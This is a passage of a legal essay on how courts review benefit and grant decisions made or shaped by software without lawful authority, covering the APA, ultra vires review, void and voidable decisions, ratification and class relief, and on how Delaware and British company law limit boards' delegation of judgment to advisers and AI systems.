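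Even an accurate comparison of a regulation with a statute does not settle whether the regulation is lawful. The Nondelegation Project compares a regulation with the statutes the agency cited, but the authority may come from a section the agency failed to list, or a court may already have ruled on the point. A "general" grant is usually valid, since the Supreme Court has upheld powers to regulate in the "public interest". McLaughlin and Scacchi write only that the delegations and regulations they flag "may be unconstitutional or illegal". After *Loper Bright*, a court would owe the model's reading of a statute no more deference than the agency's.

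Another problem with DOGE's criterion is that a statute may permit a rule that no statute requires. A search for rules that the law does not require risks treating "may" as "may not", much as the Australian cancellation system treated it as "must". An agency can generally repeal a rule that Congress left to its choice, but it needs a good reason. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court held that an agency acted unlawfully when it withdrew a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars without adequately explaining why.

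## How courts review an unauthorised automated decision and what follows

The warehouse worker may have a good argument that the decision to refuse him was unlawful and still get nothing from it. He has to find a court with power to hear him, obtain evidence of what the program did, and win an order that changes his position. If the program also refused thousands of other people, someone also has to decide what happens to them.

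### Ordinary review in the United States

An American lawyer would first look for a route to court in the benefits statute. The Social Security Act, for example, requires claimants to go through the agency's appeals and then gives them sixty days to sue. Where Congress has provided no special route, claimants normally use the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which requires courts to set aside agency action that is arbitrary, unconstitutional or beyond the agency's statutory authority. Claimants don't have to pass any special test to argue under the APA that an official exceeded her powers.

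Under the APA, courts can review only final agency action. An action is final under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A refusal letter qualifies. A score of 0.83 probably doesn't if a caseworker still has to decide, although the claimant can challenge the score as part of the reasoning behind the refusal. The agency's purchase of the program probably doesn't qualify either. A standing instruction to refuse everyone who scores above 0.80 is easier to challenge, because the APA's definition of a rule includes general statements that put a statute into effect. The Arkansas court reached a similar result under state law when it treated the home-care algorithm as a rule.

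In *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), the Supreme Court held that challengers must identify particular actions and cannot ask a judge to reform a programme. This is an obstacle for a claimant who wants to challenge an agency's whole use of AI. A complaint that the agency relies too much on software is a matter for Congress, but a court can hear a claim that the agency refused someone under a cut-off that no official approved.

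Deadlines for challenging a decision are a particular problem with software, because people may not learn for years that a program was involved. *Bowen v. City of New York* (1986) helps people in this position. The Social Security Administration had an unpublished policy of presuming that many people with serious mental illness could still do unskilled work. The Supreme Court allowed claimants to join a class action even if they had missed the sixty-day deadline or skipped the internal appeals, because they could not have known about the policy. A cut-off value hidden in a vendor's software settings is at least as hard to discover as that policy was.

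### What the court needs to see of the system

A court reviewing a decision under the APA looks at "the whole record", which in practice usually means whatever the agency files. Which evidence matters depends on the objection to the decision.

| The claimant's objection | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| The program decided, not the official | Logs of when she opened the file, saw the output and approved it |
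| The program applied the wrong test | For fixed rules, the code in force that day; for a trained model, its target, cut-off and test results |
| The program used a factor the statute excludes | The list of inputs, and the results of rerunning the file with that factor changed |
| The agency made up its reasons afterwards | The prompt, the output and the draft letter, with their dates |

The agency has to keep the version of the model it used at the time. A language model's answers can vary between runs, so the saved output may be the only good evidence of what the caseworker read.

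Judges have begun to order this kind of disclosure. Plaintiffs challenging the termination of federal health research grants asked for several additions to the government's record. Young (2025), in *Order on Motion to Complete the Administrative Record*, granted the request about AI with the words "AI Use: Allowed" but gave no reasons, so other judges need not follow that ruling. He refused to order metadata, the data about when and how people created files, for the APA claims, but let the plaintiffs ask for it again on their other claims. On the forms used to terminate grants, Young wrote that "guidance" is not "deliberation". A claimant could make the same argument about a prompt that tells a model how to sort cases, if the agency tries to withhold it as an internal deliberation.

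In the humanities grants case, McMahon held that the record had to include material from every body that shaped the terminations, including DOGE. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the missing material included a shared spreadsheet edited by officials from different agencies. In February 2026 she ordered the government to hand over 96 documents it had withheld as privileged. She found that officials who were not lawyers had been coordinating between agencies rather than seeking legal advice. That reasoning would defeat a claim of attorney-client privilege over most AI prompts, but it doesn't settle whether the deliberative process privilege protects them.

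An agency that loses its logs may escape punishment. McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some of their messages were lost. McMahon criticised this but imposed no sanction. The plaintiffs had won without the messages, so the loss had not harmed them, and they had not proved that anyone meant to deprive them of evidence. Without proof of that intent, a federal judge may not presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the agency, even if the agency was grossly negligent. A benefit claimant whose case depends on a missing log could show harm much more easily, but would still have to prove intent to get that presumption.

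### When no statute provides for review

Even when no statute gives a claimant a route to court, federal judges can stop officials from acting without authority. This power, called nonstatutory ultra vires review, is older than the APA, and the Supreme Court keeps it narrow.

The leading case is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). A union of professional employees at a Westinghouse plant wanted to bargain separately from other staff. The labour relations statute said that the National Labor Relations Board "shall not" put professionals in a mixed bargaining unit unless most of them vote for it. The Board put them in a mixed unit anyway and refused to hold a vote. The statute gave the union no way to challenge the Board's decision directly, but the Supreme Court let it sue because the Board had used a power that Congress had specifically withheld.

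The U.S. Supreme Court's *NRC v. Texas* (2025) shows how narrow ultra vires review is under *Kyne*. Texas and the company Fasken objected to a federal licence for storing nuclear waste in the state. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not admitted them as parties to its licensing proceeding, so they could not challenge the licence in court the usual way, and they argued instead that it was ultra vires. Justice Kavanaugh (2025), writing for six justices, rejected this argument because they could have asked a court to review the Commission's refusal to admit them, and because they had presented an ordinary dispute about the extent of the agency's authority as an ultra vires claim. Such a claim needs more than an arguable misreading of the agency's statute. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory Body Can Issue Licenses* reported that the Court called this kind of claim a "Hail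 Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

Lower courts now apply a test with three parts:

1. No statute expressly rules out all judicial review.
2. The claimant has no other procedure for getting the claim reviewed.
3. The agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition in the statute that is clear and mandatory.

The warehouse worker would normally fail the second part, because he can use the APA or whatever appeal the benefits statute provides. He would probably fail the third as well, because few statutes say that an official "shall not" use software, and a command such as "the Commissioner shall decide each claim" only implies a prohibition. The action is more useful against people who act outside an agency's ordinary processes. Farah (2025), in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions*, cited two legal experts who thought the ruling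 might limit ultra vires claims generally. Lawfare's *NRC v. Texas and Nonstatutory Review of Executive Action* gives a more optimistic view, that the action will remain valuable, especially against the president. The humanities case supports this view, though the appeals court has yet to rule.

### How the humanities plaintiffs passed the test

In July 2025 McMahon had granted a preliminary injunction partly because the plaintiffs were likely to win under the APA. But two emergency orders from the Supreme Court, one that April and one in August, suggested that many APA challenges to cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims. The Tucker Act sends claims for money under government contracts to that court, and a grant is somewhat like a contract. The August order split the justices 4–1–4. Justice Barrett's deciding vote left a challenge to an agency's guidance in the ordinary federal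 court but sent the challenge to the resulting terminations to the Court of Federal Claims. The Authors Guild then conceded that these orders appeared to rule out its APA claims, and McMahon decided the case on the Constitution and on ultra vires review.

She quickly resolved the first part of the test. Congress has barred review in other statutes, as it did for most lawsuits to stop the collection of a tax, but the humanities statute contains no similar bar.

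On the second part, McMahon held that the Court of Federal Claims was no alternative because it could not give the plaintiffs the order they wanted. The APA route was doubtful because the APA covers only agencies, and the government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE was a purely advisory body and not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The government could hardly then rely on the APA as an alternative. This is persuasive as a matter of fairness, but the test requires that there be no other procedure, and McMahon found only that the APA route was uncertain "at best". She expressly declined to decide whether DOGE was an agency under the APA.

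The third part caused the most difficulty. No provision expressly bars DOGE from cancelling humanities grants, since DOGE did not exist when Congress passed the statute. The statute does provide that the chairperson "shall not approve or disapprove" an application before hearing from the council, but McMahon admitted that this concerns awarding grants, not ending them. The government can therefore object that a lack of authority is not enough, because the Supreme Court also requires the breach of a specific prohibition.

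McMahon answered that Congress had never given DOGE a power, so DOGE had not misread one. She followed another federal trial judge, who had allowed a claim against DOGE without requiring the plaintiffs to point to a specific provision. She also relied on *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised the seizure.

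Her answer fits the purpose of requiring a specific prohibition, which is to keep people from turning every disagreement about the reach of a power into an ultra vires claim. That risk hardly arises when the defendant has no power at all. It would be odd if a court could stop a labour board that exceeded its powers but not an outsider who took over the board without any authority. Her answer is weak, though, in that it depends so much on who made the decision. If the appeals court decides that the chair made the terminations, the claim would look more like the one that failed in *NRC v. Texas*. The plaintiffs might still keep their victory, because McMahon held that the constitutional violations justified the same relief.

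A benefit claimant will probably avoid most of the Tucker Act problems because a statutory benefit is not a contract. The law on cancelled grants is still unsettled. In August 2026 a federal appeals court blocked the administration's mass freeze of environmental and infrastructure grants but held that agencies cannot be forced to pay them out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). In November the Supreme Court declined to hear a case about cancelled grants to University of California researchers (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*). That refusal sets no precedent, so the lower courts still have to rely on the emergency orders.

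### Void and voidable at scale

Suppose the benefits program decided 40,000 claims before a court ruled that the agency had no power to let software decide them. It approved 30,000 and refused 10,000. If all these decisions were void, the refused claimants can demand new decisions however much time has passed, but the 30,000 who were paid have also lost the legal basis for their payments. If the decisions were only voidable, the approvals are safe for now, but so is every refusal that nobody challenges in time. (Company lawyers use the same two words for the acts of boards, with somewhat different results.)

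A lack of authority affects every decision the program made, while a mistaken rule, such as refusing anyone who has worked in the past month, affects only the people refused under it.

British law starts from the position that a decision made without legal power is void. In *Anisminic* (1969), a commission had refused a company compensation for property lost in Egypt, and a statute barred courts from questioning the commission's "determination". The House of Lords held that the commission had misunderstood its task and decided on a ground it had no right to consider, so its refusal was not a determination and the statute did not protect it.

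In *Majera* (2021), the UK Supreme Court showed why officials cannot act on that theory by themselves. A tribunal had released a man from immigration detention on bail, but its order lacked a condition the statute required. The Home Secretary treated the order as void and imposed stricter restrictions. The Court held that the government had to obey the order until a court set it aside. The case concerned a tribunal's order, which there is a special duty to obey, but Lord Reed also rejected the idea that an unlawful administrative act never has any legal effect. A British benefits office would therefore be unwise to stop 30,000 payments just because its lawyers concluded that the approvals were void.

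Australian courts give agencies more freedom to correct themselves. In *Bhardwaj* (2002), a student's adviser faxed a tribunal the evening before a hearing to say that the student was ill. The fax did not reach the tribunal member, who upheld the cancellation of the student's visa without hearing him. When the tribunal learned of the fax, it held a hearing and reversed the result. The minister argued that the tribunal had already used up its power, but the High Court held that the first decision was, in law, "no decision at all", so the tribunal still had to review the cancellation. On this reasoning, an Australian agency that discovers a serious legal flaw in its software can often redo the refusals without waiting for the people affected to sue. A later Federal Court decision, *Jadwan* (2003), cautioned that such a decision may still have some legal consequences, depending on the statute.

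American judges mostly focus on what to do with the decision rather than on its legal status. They can vacate it (set it aside) and send the claim back to the agency. In some cases they send the claim back without vacating the decision, after weighing how serious the defect is against how much disruption vacating would cause. This allows a court to vacate the refusals and leave the approvals in place. In 2022, Parliament gave judges in England a comparable power to delay an order quashing a decision or limit the order's retrospective effect.

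The people who were paid need this protection because American law gives them few rights when they rely on an official mistake. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired navy welder earned too much after a government employee gave him outdated advice, and lost six months of disability benefits. The Supreme Court held that bad advice could not entitle him to money that Congress had not authorised. Statutes can soften the result, as the Social Security Act does by letting the agency forgive an overpayment if the person was not at fault and repayment would be unfair. Many people whom the program approved will also have been eligible all along, so a lawful second decision would approve them again.

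### Relief for everyone the system affected

Until recently, one claimant could persuade a federal judge to block an unlawful policy throughout the country. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that such universal injunctions probably exceed the powers of federal courts. An injunction may go no further than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

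This limit is severe for automated decisions because complete relief for the warehouse worker is only a lawful decision on his own claim. The agency can have a caseworker read his file and still use the program to refuse everyone else. A claimant could get around the limit by bringing a class action. If he can show that the cut-off is a rule, he could also ask a judge to vacate it for everybody under the APA, since the Court did not decide whether judges may still do that.

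In the humanities case, McMahon certified a class under the part of the federal rules that covers a defendant who has treated a whole group alike. The government objected that somebody would have to examine each grant to see whether it really concerned DEI. She replied that this was irrelevant because the grants had all gone through the same process. Many of the DEI labels were plainly wrong, but every grant with the label went on the termination list, whether or not the label was correct.

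The same argument should work well for software, which treats people more uniformly than many caseworkers could. Whether the vendor lawfully chose the cut-off has the same answer for every class member. That answer will not show which members are actually disabled, though, so the natural remedy is a court order that the agency decide all the claims again. This kind of class action is also unsuitable for money claims that differ from person to person. If officials really did review some of the program's refusals, the agency will argue that the class includes people with different complaints, and a judge may have to divide it. The court in McMahon used two subclasses, one for grants with the DEI label and one for the rest.

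Her order also required the government to send written notice of the ruling to every affected recipient, not only the named plaintiffs, and barred it from giving the money to others on the basis of the terminations. The government could still end individual grants on lawful grounds. Notice may be the most valuable of these terms for people harmed by software, since many of them will not know they have a claim.

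In August 2026 McMahon ordered the government to hold back 2.5% of the grant money for a possible award of attorneys' fees. The plaintiffs had asked for 15%, but she reasoned that any money held in reserve would be unavailable for the humanities.

### Ratification by the proper official

If the wrong person made a decision, an agency may prefer to repair it instead of defending it. The right official can sometimes ratify the decision, which means adopting it as her own. A federal appeals court, in *Advanced Disposal Services v. NLRB* (2016), listed three conditions. The official must have the authority to take the action when she ratifies it, must know fully what she is ratifying, and must make a detached and considered decision to affirm it. Ratification can also come too late. In a 1994 case, the Supreme Court refused to let the Solicitor General approve an agency's unauthorised appeal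 after the filing deadline, because by then he could not have filed it himself.

The Commissioner might try to ratify the program's 10,000 refusals by signing a list. She would have the authority, but she would know almost nothing about the claims, so her signature would probably fail the second and third conditions. Caseworkers with authority to decide claims could instead review each file. At twenty minutes per file, this would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two months for a team of ten. A large agency could manage that, but it would no longer be ratification in any useful sense, because the caseworkers would be making the decisions for the first time.

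Ratification cures only the defect that the wrong actor made the decision. If the program applied the wrong test or discriminated by race, the Commissioner would be ratifying a decision that was still unlawful. The humanities chair could not validate the terminations by ratifying them either, because McMahon barred the government from ending the same grants again on the same grounds.

### Retrospective statutes

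The legislature can go further and declare that unauthorised decisions were valid all along, as the British Parliament did in 2006 for the Housing Corporation's forty years of unlawful delegation. Congress can do the same. In *United States v. Heinszen* (1907), importers sued to recover duties that the president had collected in the Philippines without authority. Congress ratified the collection while the case was pending, and the Supreme Court upheld the ratification. But a legislature can validate only what it had the power to authorise, so Congress could not ratify a program that violated the Constitution.

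Australia used this method in 2025 for a practice called income apportionment, which was separate from Robodebt. Until December 2020, its social security law counted wages in the fortnight when a person earned them. Payslips often covered parts of two benefit fortnights and did not show which days the person had worked, so officials spread the pay evenly over the days the payslip covered. In 2023 the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the law did not allow this. The 2025 Act validated past use of income apportionment and set up a scheme of limited payments for people the practice had affected.

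The errors could go in either direction. For example, under the 2016–17 income test, a woman's payslip might cover the last week of one benefit fortnight and the first week of the next. She might have earned all the pay in the earlier week and had no other income.

| Pay on the payslip | Correct reduction in benefit | Reduction after apportionment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$400 | A$162.60 | 2 × A$48.00 = A$96.00 | Overpaid by A$66.60 |
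| A$1,400 | about A$530 (the whole payment for one fortnight) | 2 × A$342.60 = A$685.20 | Underpaid by about A$155 |

A statute that makes the method valid protects the woman in the first row from a debt but takes away the second woman's claim to arrears. The best argument for it is that many of the payslips are decades old and nobody can reconstruct which shifts people worked. A fairer law could have protected everyone from new debts and still let people who had the evidence claim what they were owed. Retrospective validation also lets the body that broke the law decide the consequences, and an agency that expects validation has less reason to check its software before using it.

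### Where judicial review fits AI badly

In Britain a claimant would use judicial review, in which a court decides whether a decision was lawful but not whether it was the right one. In his lecture to government lawyers, Sales explained that the procedure is meant for disputes about law in which the facts are largely agreed. There are normally no live witnesses, experts or orders to disclose documents. Instead, a duty of candour requires the public authority to explain the relevant facts fully to the court.

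A duty to explain is of limited use if the authority does not understand its own system. Sales gives three reasons why a system may be opaque. A vendor may keep its workings secret to protect its property, the people involved may be unable to read code, or the system may be too complex for anyone to follow. The first two have remedies. Courts could order disclosure of the code to a small group bound to confidentiality, as they do in trade secret disputes, and they could admit experts to explain it. Sales thinks they may also have to let each side cross-examine the other's experts, which he calls alien to the traditional process. English courts already accept expert evidence when a claimant alleges a serious technical error, so admitting experts to explain code would extend an existing exception.

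None of these remedies makes a truly unintelligible model intelligible, so for such systems Sales would have courts look at the people around the model. An official should be able to show that she exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the result, and considered all the relevant data. Courts should examine whether she thought about how the inputs relate to the purpose of the decision, how accurate the system is in live use, what the model leaves out, and how uncertain the link is between the inputs and the prediction. A judge can assess this without understanding the mathematics. Sales also expects design documents and training manuals to become important evidence, because they describe the system in ordinary language.

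Sales is more lenient about reasons. British courts distrust explanations that a public body produces after someone has sued. Sales would in principle apply the same distrust to automated decisions, but he would more readily accept later reasons where the authority gave none at the time, because a fast system may not be able to produce them on the spot. American courts are stricter about later reasons, at least formally, and their approach seems safer for language models, which produce justifications so easily. Sales partly addresses this concern by asking courts to take special care when the responsible official cannot explain the result herself.

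Proof is harder still. Sales asks whether a claimant will have to show that an entire system is flawed, which would be far harder than showing a mistake in one decision, and he calls for a tailored approach to the burden and standard of proof. What the claimant must prove could depend on the remedy he seeks. To overturn his own refusal, the warehouse worker should need to show only that the program or the caseworker dealt with his claim unlawfully. To stop the agency from using the program, he should have to prove a flaw in the program itself. If the program follows fixed rules, a single unlawful line of code may be enough. If it is a trained model, one wrong result proves little, because every model makes some mistakes, so he would need data on many other people's claims. The agency has that data and he doesn't, which is a good reason to make the agency produce its test results once he has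 shown that something probably went wrong. He would also have to act quickly, since a claimant in England normally has to start judicial review promptly and within three months at most.

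## How company law limits delegation by boards

Victorian companies, much like public agencies today, could do only what their founding documents allowed, and anything beyond that was void. Legislatures have since removed this limit almost entirely for companies but kept it for public bodies. Company law still restricts how far directors may delegate their judgment, and the cases on that restriction fit AI systems surprisingly well.

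### Ashbury and the Belgian railway

In *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Co v Riche* (1875), the company's memorandum of association stated its purposes as making and selling railway carriages and equipment and working as mechanical engineers and general contractors. The directors bought the right to build a railway in Belgium and hired Riche to build it. The company later backed out, and he sued. The House of Lords read "general contractors" to cover only contracts connected with mechanical engineering. Building a railway fell outside the memorandum, so the contract was void from the start. Even a unanimous shareholder vote could not have ratified it, because shareholders could not give the company a power that the Companies Act withheld.

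The rule was meant to protect investors and lenders, who could read the memorandum and know what the company would do with their money. It hurt suppliers, who could finish the work and then learn they had no contract. Lawyers got around it by drafting lists of purposes long enough to cover almost any business.

Legislatures eventually abandoned the ultra vires rule. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, a company's purposes are unlimited unless its constitution restricts them, and section 39 prevents anyone from challenging the validity of a company's act on the ground that its constitution denied it the capacity. Section 124 of the General Corporation Law does much the same in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. A Delaware shareholder can still ask a court to stop an unauthorised act, and the company can sue the directors responsible, but a contract like Riche's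 would normally be enforceable today.

### The councils that bet on interest rates

Banks that dealt with British local councils in the 1980s had no such protection. The London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham entered into nearly 600 derivatives transactions between 1987 and 1989, according to *Thirty years of ultra vires*. Many were interest-rate swaps, in which two parties exchange interest payments on a sum that neither lends to the other.

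Suppose the sum is £10 million, and the council receives a fixed 10% a year and pays the market rate. If the market rate falls to 8%, the council gains £200,000 a year. If it rises to 14%, the council loses £400,000 a year. A borrower can use a swap to make the cost of an existing loan more predictable, but anyone can use one to bet on interest rates.

Some swaps also appealed to councils because the bank paid them a lump sum at the start, as the House of Lords described in *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. Islington London Borough Council* (1996). The payment worked much like a loan, but it let councils whose revenue the government had capped raise cash outside the statutory controls.

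The auditor responsible for Hammersmith challenged the swaps, and in *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others* (1991) the House of Lords held that councils had no power to make them. According to Maitland Chambers' case summary, *Hazell v Hammersmith & Fulham LBC*, the banks argued that a council's power to do things incidental to its functions covered at least the swaps that replaced or reshaped interest on existing debt. The judges held that Parliament's detailed code for council borrowing left no room for an implied power to swap. The statute also did not let a council delegate borrowing to a committee or an officer, so neither could have entered into swaps as part of that function.

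The banks therefore had no contracts to enforce, although they could sue to recover money they had paid. On the day of the ruling, a minister told Parliament that the position of ordinary lenders was different (Hansard's *HL Deb 24 January 1991 vol 525 c16WA* (1991)). Someone who lends to a council is entitled to repayment and does not have to ask whether the council has power to borrow, so the banks would have been protected if they had made ordinary loans.

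Parliament has since widened councils' powers through the Localism Act 2011, which lets an English council do anything that individuals generally may do. This may help to explain how Plymouth City Council could recently enter into the swap that Waller and Dorling discuss in *Interest rate swaps*. But the wider power came from Parliament, and the residents of Hammersmith could not have approved the 1980s swaps by vote.

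### What directors have to do themselves

Under section 141(a) of the Delaware statute, a company's business must be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The words "under the direction of" let directors leave nearly all the daily work to officers and employees, but the directors must still direct the business.

Section 141(b) requires every director to be a natural person (a human). In 2014 a venture capital firm claimed to have appointed a program called Vital to its board. Vital sifted research on drugs for age-related diseases and advised on whether to invest, but it had no vote. Business Law Today notes that a Delaware company could not lawfully have given it a seat. This rule does not stop human directors from doing whatever a program recommends.

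Under Section 141(e), directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers and employees, and on outside experts chosen with reasonable care. The provision describes experts as persons, so a program's output fits it best when a qualified human presents it. A legal briefing on Mondaq similarly suggests that reliance on AI analysis is more likely to be reasonable if qualified people have reviewed the output and remain accountable for the recommendation.

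Putting an AI specialist on the board might not help much. According to a memo summarised in The D&O Diary's *AI and Corporate Governance* (2026), the other directors may defer to the specialist and have less reason to learn about AI themselves.

The closest precedent for a board that commits itself to a program's answer involves Carlisle Corporation, whose directors agreed in August 1949 to buy Dart Truck Company with Carlisle shares. For each Dart share, Carlisle would pay the number of shares that an independent appraiser thought fair, up to 218. At the maximum, Carlisle would have issued 174,400 new shares on top of the 208,904 already outstanding, giving Dart's owners about 45% of Carlisle. Carlisle could not withdraw the offer before the end of November, and the appraiser had not yet reported.

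A Carlisle shareholder sued, and Vice Chancellor Seitz of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, blocked the deal in *Field v. Carlisle Corp.* (1949). The statute required the directors to set the value, so Seitz held that they had to make the final decision themselves. They could still use an appraiser, and he thought that failing to use one might sometimes be gross misconduct. Carlisle argued that the law protected directors who relied on an appraiser. Seitz replied that "reliance assumes knowledge of the report", and these directors had bound the company before they saw one.

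Seitz was not persuaded by the upper limit either, because 218 was only Dart's asking price. The directors had offered 175 at the same meeting, and the difference was worth about $100,000. He did not decide whether directors could do their duty by choosing a reasonable range themselves. His ruling concerned only the value of property that a company accepts for its shares. Delaware has since given boards more freedom to delegate share issues, so the same deal might be lawful today. But his distinction between reading advice and promising to obey it does not depend on those details.

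Seitz applied a broader test in *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956). *Corporations*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, describes the agreement in what appears to be the same case. The majority shareholders of a closely held company agreed to vote their shares as a block for ten years. Any seven of their "agents" would direct the vote, or an arbitrator would if the agents could not agree. The agents also sat on the board, and the agreement could force them to vote as directors against their own judgment. Seitz held the parts that controlled directors invalid because they removed "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own best judgment on management.

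Directors may still make it expensive to change their minds. In *Grimes v. Donald*, a case from the 1990s, a chief executive's contract entitled him to a large payment if the board interfered unreasonably with his management. The Delaware courts did not treat this as abdication, because the board could still overrule him and pay. By the same reasoning, a vendor's contract that charges a fee for departing from its program's advice would probably be lawful, though a questionable bargain.

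### Moelis and the founder's vetoes

Ken Moelis took his investment bank public in 2014. Under an agreement with the company, its board needed the approval of an entity he controlled before taking eighteen kinds of action, including borrowing more than $20 million, adopting a budget, appointing senior officers and changing the company's name. The board also had to recommend his nominees to shareholders and fill certain vacancies with people he chose.

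In February 2024 Vice Chancellor Laster held many of these terms void under section 141(a) (Potter Anderson's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*). He wrote that with the vetoes in place, "the Board is not really a board". He read section 141(a) as restricting agreements about a company's internal government, but not ordinary commercial contracts.

The legislature responded within months with section 122(18), which took effect on 1 August 2024. It lets a company give shareholders vetoes, approval rights and promises about what it will do, provided that the company receives something in return and its charter could lawfully contain the same terms. The new section did not apply to cases already in court (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*, 2026), so the appeal continued under the old law.

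On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed Laster's decision. Potter Anderson's *W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* sets out the reasoning. To show that the terms were void, the shareholder had to prove that the company had no lawful way to achieve the same arrangement. The company could have put the terms in its charter, so they were at most voidable. A company can defend a voidable act by showing that the challenger waited too long, a defence called laches. The shareholder had sued almost nine years after the company signed the agreement, and the usual limit was three years. The shareholder argued that the vetoes were a continuing wrong, but the court treated the 2014 signing as a single act with lasting effects.

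The court did not decide whether the vetoes breached section 141(a), so its ruling gives little guidance on how much power a board may give away. It gives far more guidance on the consequences of giving away too much.

*Stockholders Agreement Challenge Ends Like Moelis* (2026) reports that the same court followed *Moelis* in a similar case on 7 May 2026. In June, Laster (2026) worked out the consequences of the reversal of his earlier ruling in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*. He called the new test "hypothetical legal significance", because an act is not void if the company could hypothetically have reached the same result lawfully. He welcomed the test because, under older cases, a missed formality could make shares void and put every vote or deal that depended on them in doubt. *Restoring Equity* (Bigler and Zeberkiewicz, 2014) describes statutes that Delaware had already passed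 to let companies ratify such defects or ask a court to validate them. But companies had to take steps to use those statutes, whereas the new test applies automatically.

Laster concluded that *Abercrombie* is probably no longer good law on whether such agreements are void. He also read the Supreme Court's decision as implicitly rejecting the idea that boards have core powers that even a charter cannot restrict. So company law is moving away from anything like the "Non-Delegable Core" that *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* proposes for public decisions.

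### A board that consults a program and a board that obeys one

In a hypothetical example, the directors of a Delaware logistics company use an AI system to value warehouses they might buy. The system values one at $40 million. The finance chief explains which past sales it was trained on and warns that few were in the same region. The directors ask questions and offer $38 million. This is ordinary reliance on advice, and it would probably be lawful even if they offered exactly $40 million. It would also remain lawful if they usually followed the system, provided they understood each recommendation and were free to reject it.

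Directors can breach their duty by relying carelessly on a program. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, based on a short oral presentation and without reading the merger agreement. Directors who approve a purchase just because a program produced a number would have the same problem. Many corporate charters now protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a shareholder may recover little money even if the board was careless.

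Now suppose that, before anyone has run the system, the directors sign a contract to pay the seller in shares for the warehouse, at whatever value the system produces, up to $50 million. This is very close to *Field*. If $50 million was the seller's asking price, the limit doesn't show that the directors valued the warehouse.

The company's best answer would be that a program is easier to test than an appraiser. The directors could have run it on a hundred past sales, found that it was usually within 5% of the sale price, and chosen a range of $38 million to $42 million. They would then have used their own judgment to choose the method and the range, and used the program to calculate the figure. Businesses regularly sign contracts that tie a price to a formula or a market index. This argument is fairly strong for one warehouse but weaker for a decision that could transfer nearly half the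 company.

A resolution to sell any warehouse that scores below 0.40 is different, because it does not legally bind the directors, who can repeal it at their next meeting. The danger is that they stop reviewing the sales. Delaware's courts have said that a board may not "formally or effectively" abdicate, and a board that has not discussed a sale for three years may have effectively abdicated. A shareholder could also bring a *Caremark* claim, named after a 1996 case, which accuses directors of failing in bad faith to oversee the company. As of 14 May 2026, no Delaware court had decided such a claim about AI risk (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*).

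The hardest case arises when an investor will buy shares only if the company promises to follow the system on every acquisition for ten years. In 1956 this would have looked like the use of an arbitrator in *Abercrombie*. Today section 122(18) probably allows such a promise if the charter could contain it. The natural-person rule then matters, because section 141(a) lets a charter give the board's powers to another "person or persons", and a program is not a person. A challenger could argue that no lawful route lets a machine make the decision, so the promise is void even under *Moelis*. The company would reply that humans still decide, because the charter would only oblige them to act on an output. Laster thinks the alternative route needs only to produce a functionally equivalent result, which helps the company.

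The company probably has the better argument when the promise covers one kind of decision. If it covers the whole business, the directors have nothing left to decide, and requiring them to be human would be pointless. A court might well reject a promise that broad, although Laster's reading of *Moelis* gives it little basis for doing so, since he no longer sees a need to ask whether the restrictions go too far when taken together. Putting the promise in a bylaw instead would raise a further problem, because the Delaware Supreme Court wrote in a 2024 footnote that an invalid bylaw is void from the start. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) discusses how that fits with *Moelis*.

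A careful board would ask for an exception like the one in the *Dollens* settlement, which Laster approved. It let Goosehead's directors act without the founders' consent if they reasonably determined that their duties to the company required it. A similar clause would let the logistics company's directors reject a valuation they believed to be badly wrong, but the investor could still go to court over whether their belief was reasonable.

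### Shareholders and citizens

The reasoning in *Field* applies well to public bodies. Like Carlisle's directors, an agency that promises a vendor to act on every score commits itself in advance, before any official knows the scores. Chief Justice Hughes's rule in *Morgan* that the one who decides must hear rests on much the same reasoning.

Section 141(e) carries over less well to public decisions, because it protects directors from personal liability when they rely in good faith on experts. The warehouse worker with the injured back wants his benefit, not damages from the Commissioner of Benefits, and her good faith in relying on a respected vendor has no bearing on whether he is disabled.

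The *Moelis* test would be harmful in public law, because the legislature could have authorised almost anything that an agency does without authority. Congress could have imposed many of the tariffs in *Learning Resources* itself, but the Supreme Court still held that the president could not. If it were enough that some lawful route existed, an agency could take a power first and leave other people to find out in time to object. The test is tolerable in a company because the directors and shareholders can change the charter, and the arrangement at stake is their own. An agency cannot amend its statute, and the limits on its power would mean little if it could act as though it had.

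Shareholders can also ratify a voidable act by vote. Claimants have no such power, because only the proper official or the legislature can repair an unauthorised public decision. Shareholders who dislike how a board uses AI can also sell their shares.

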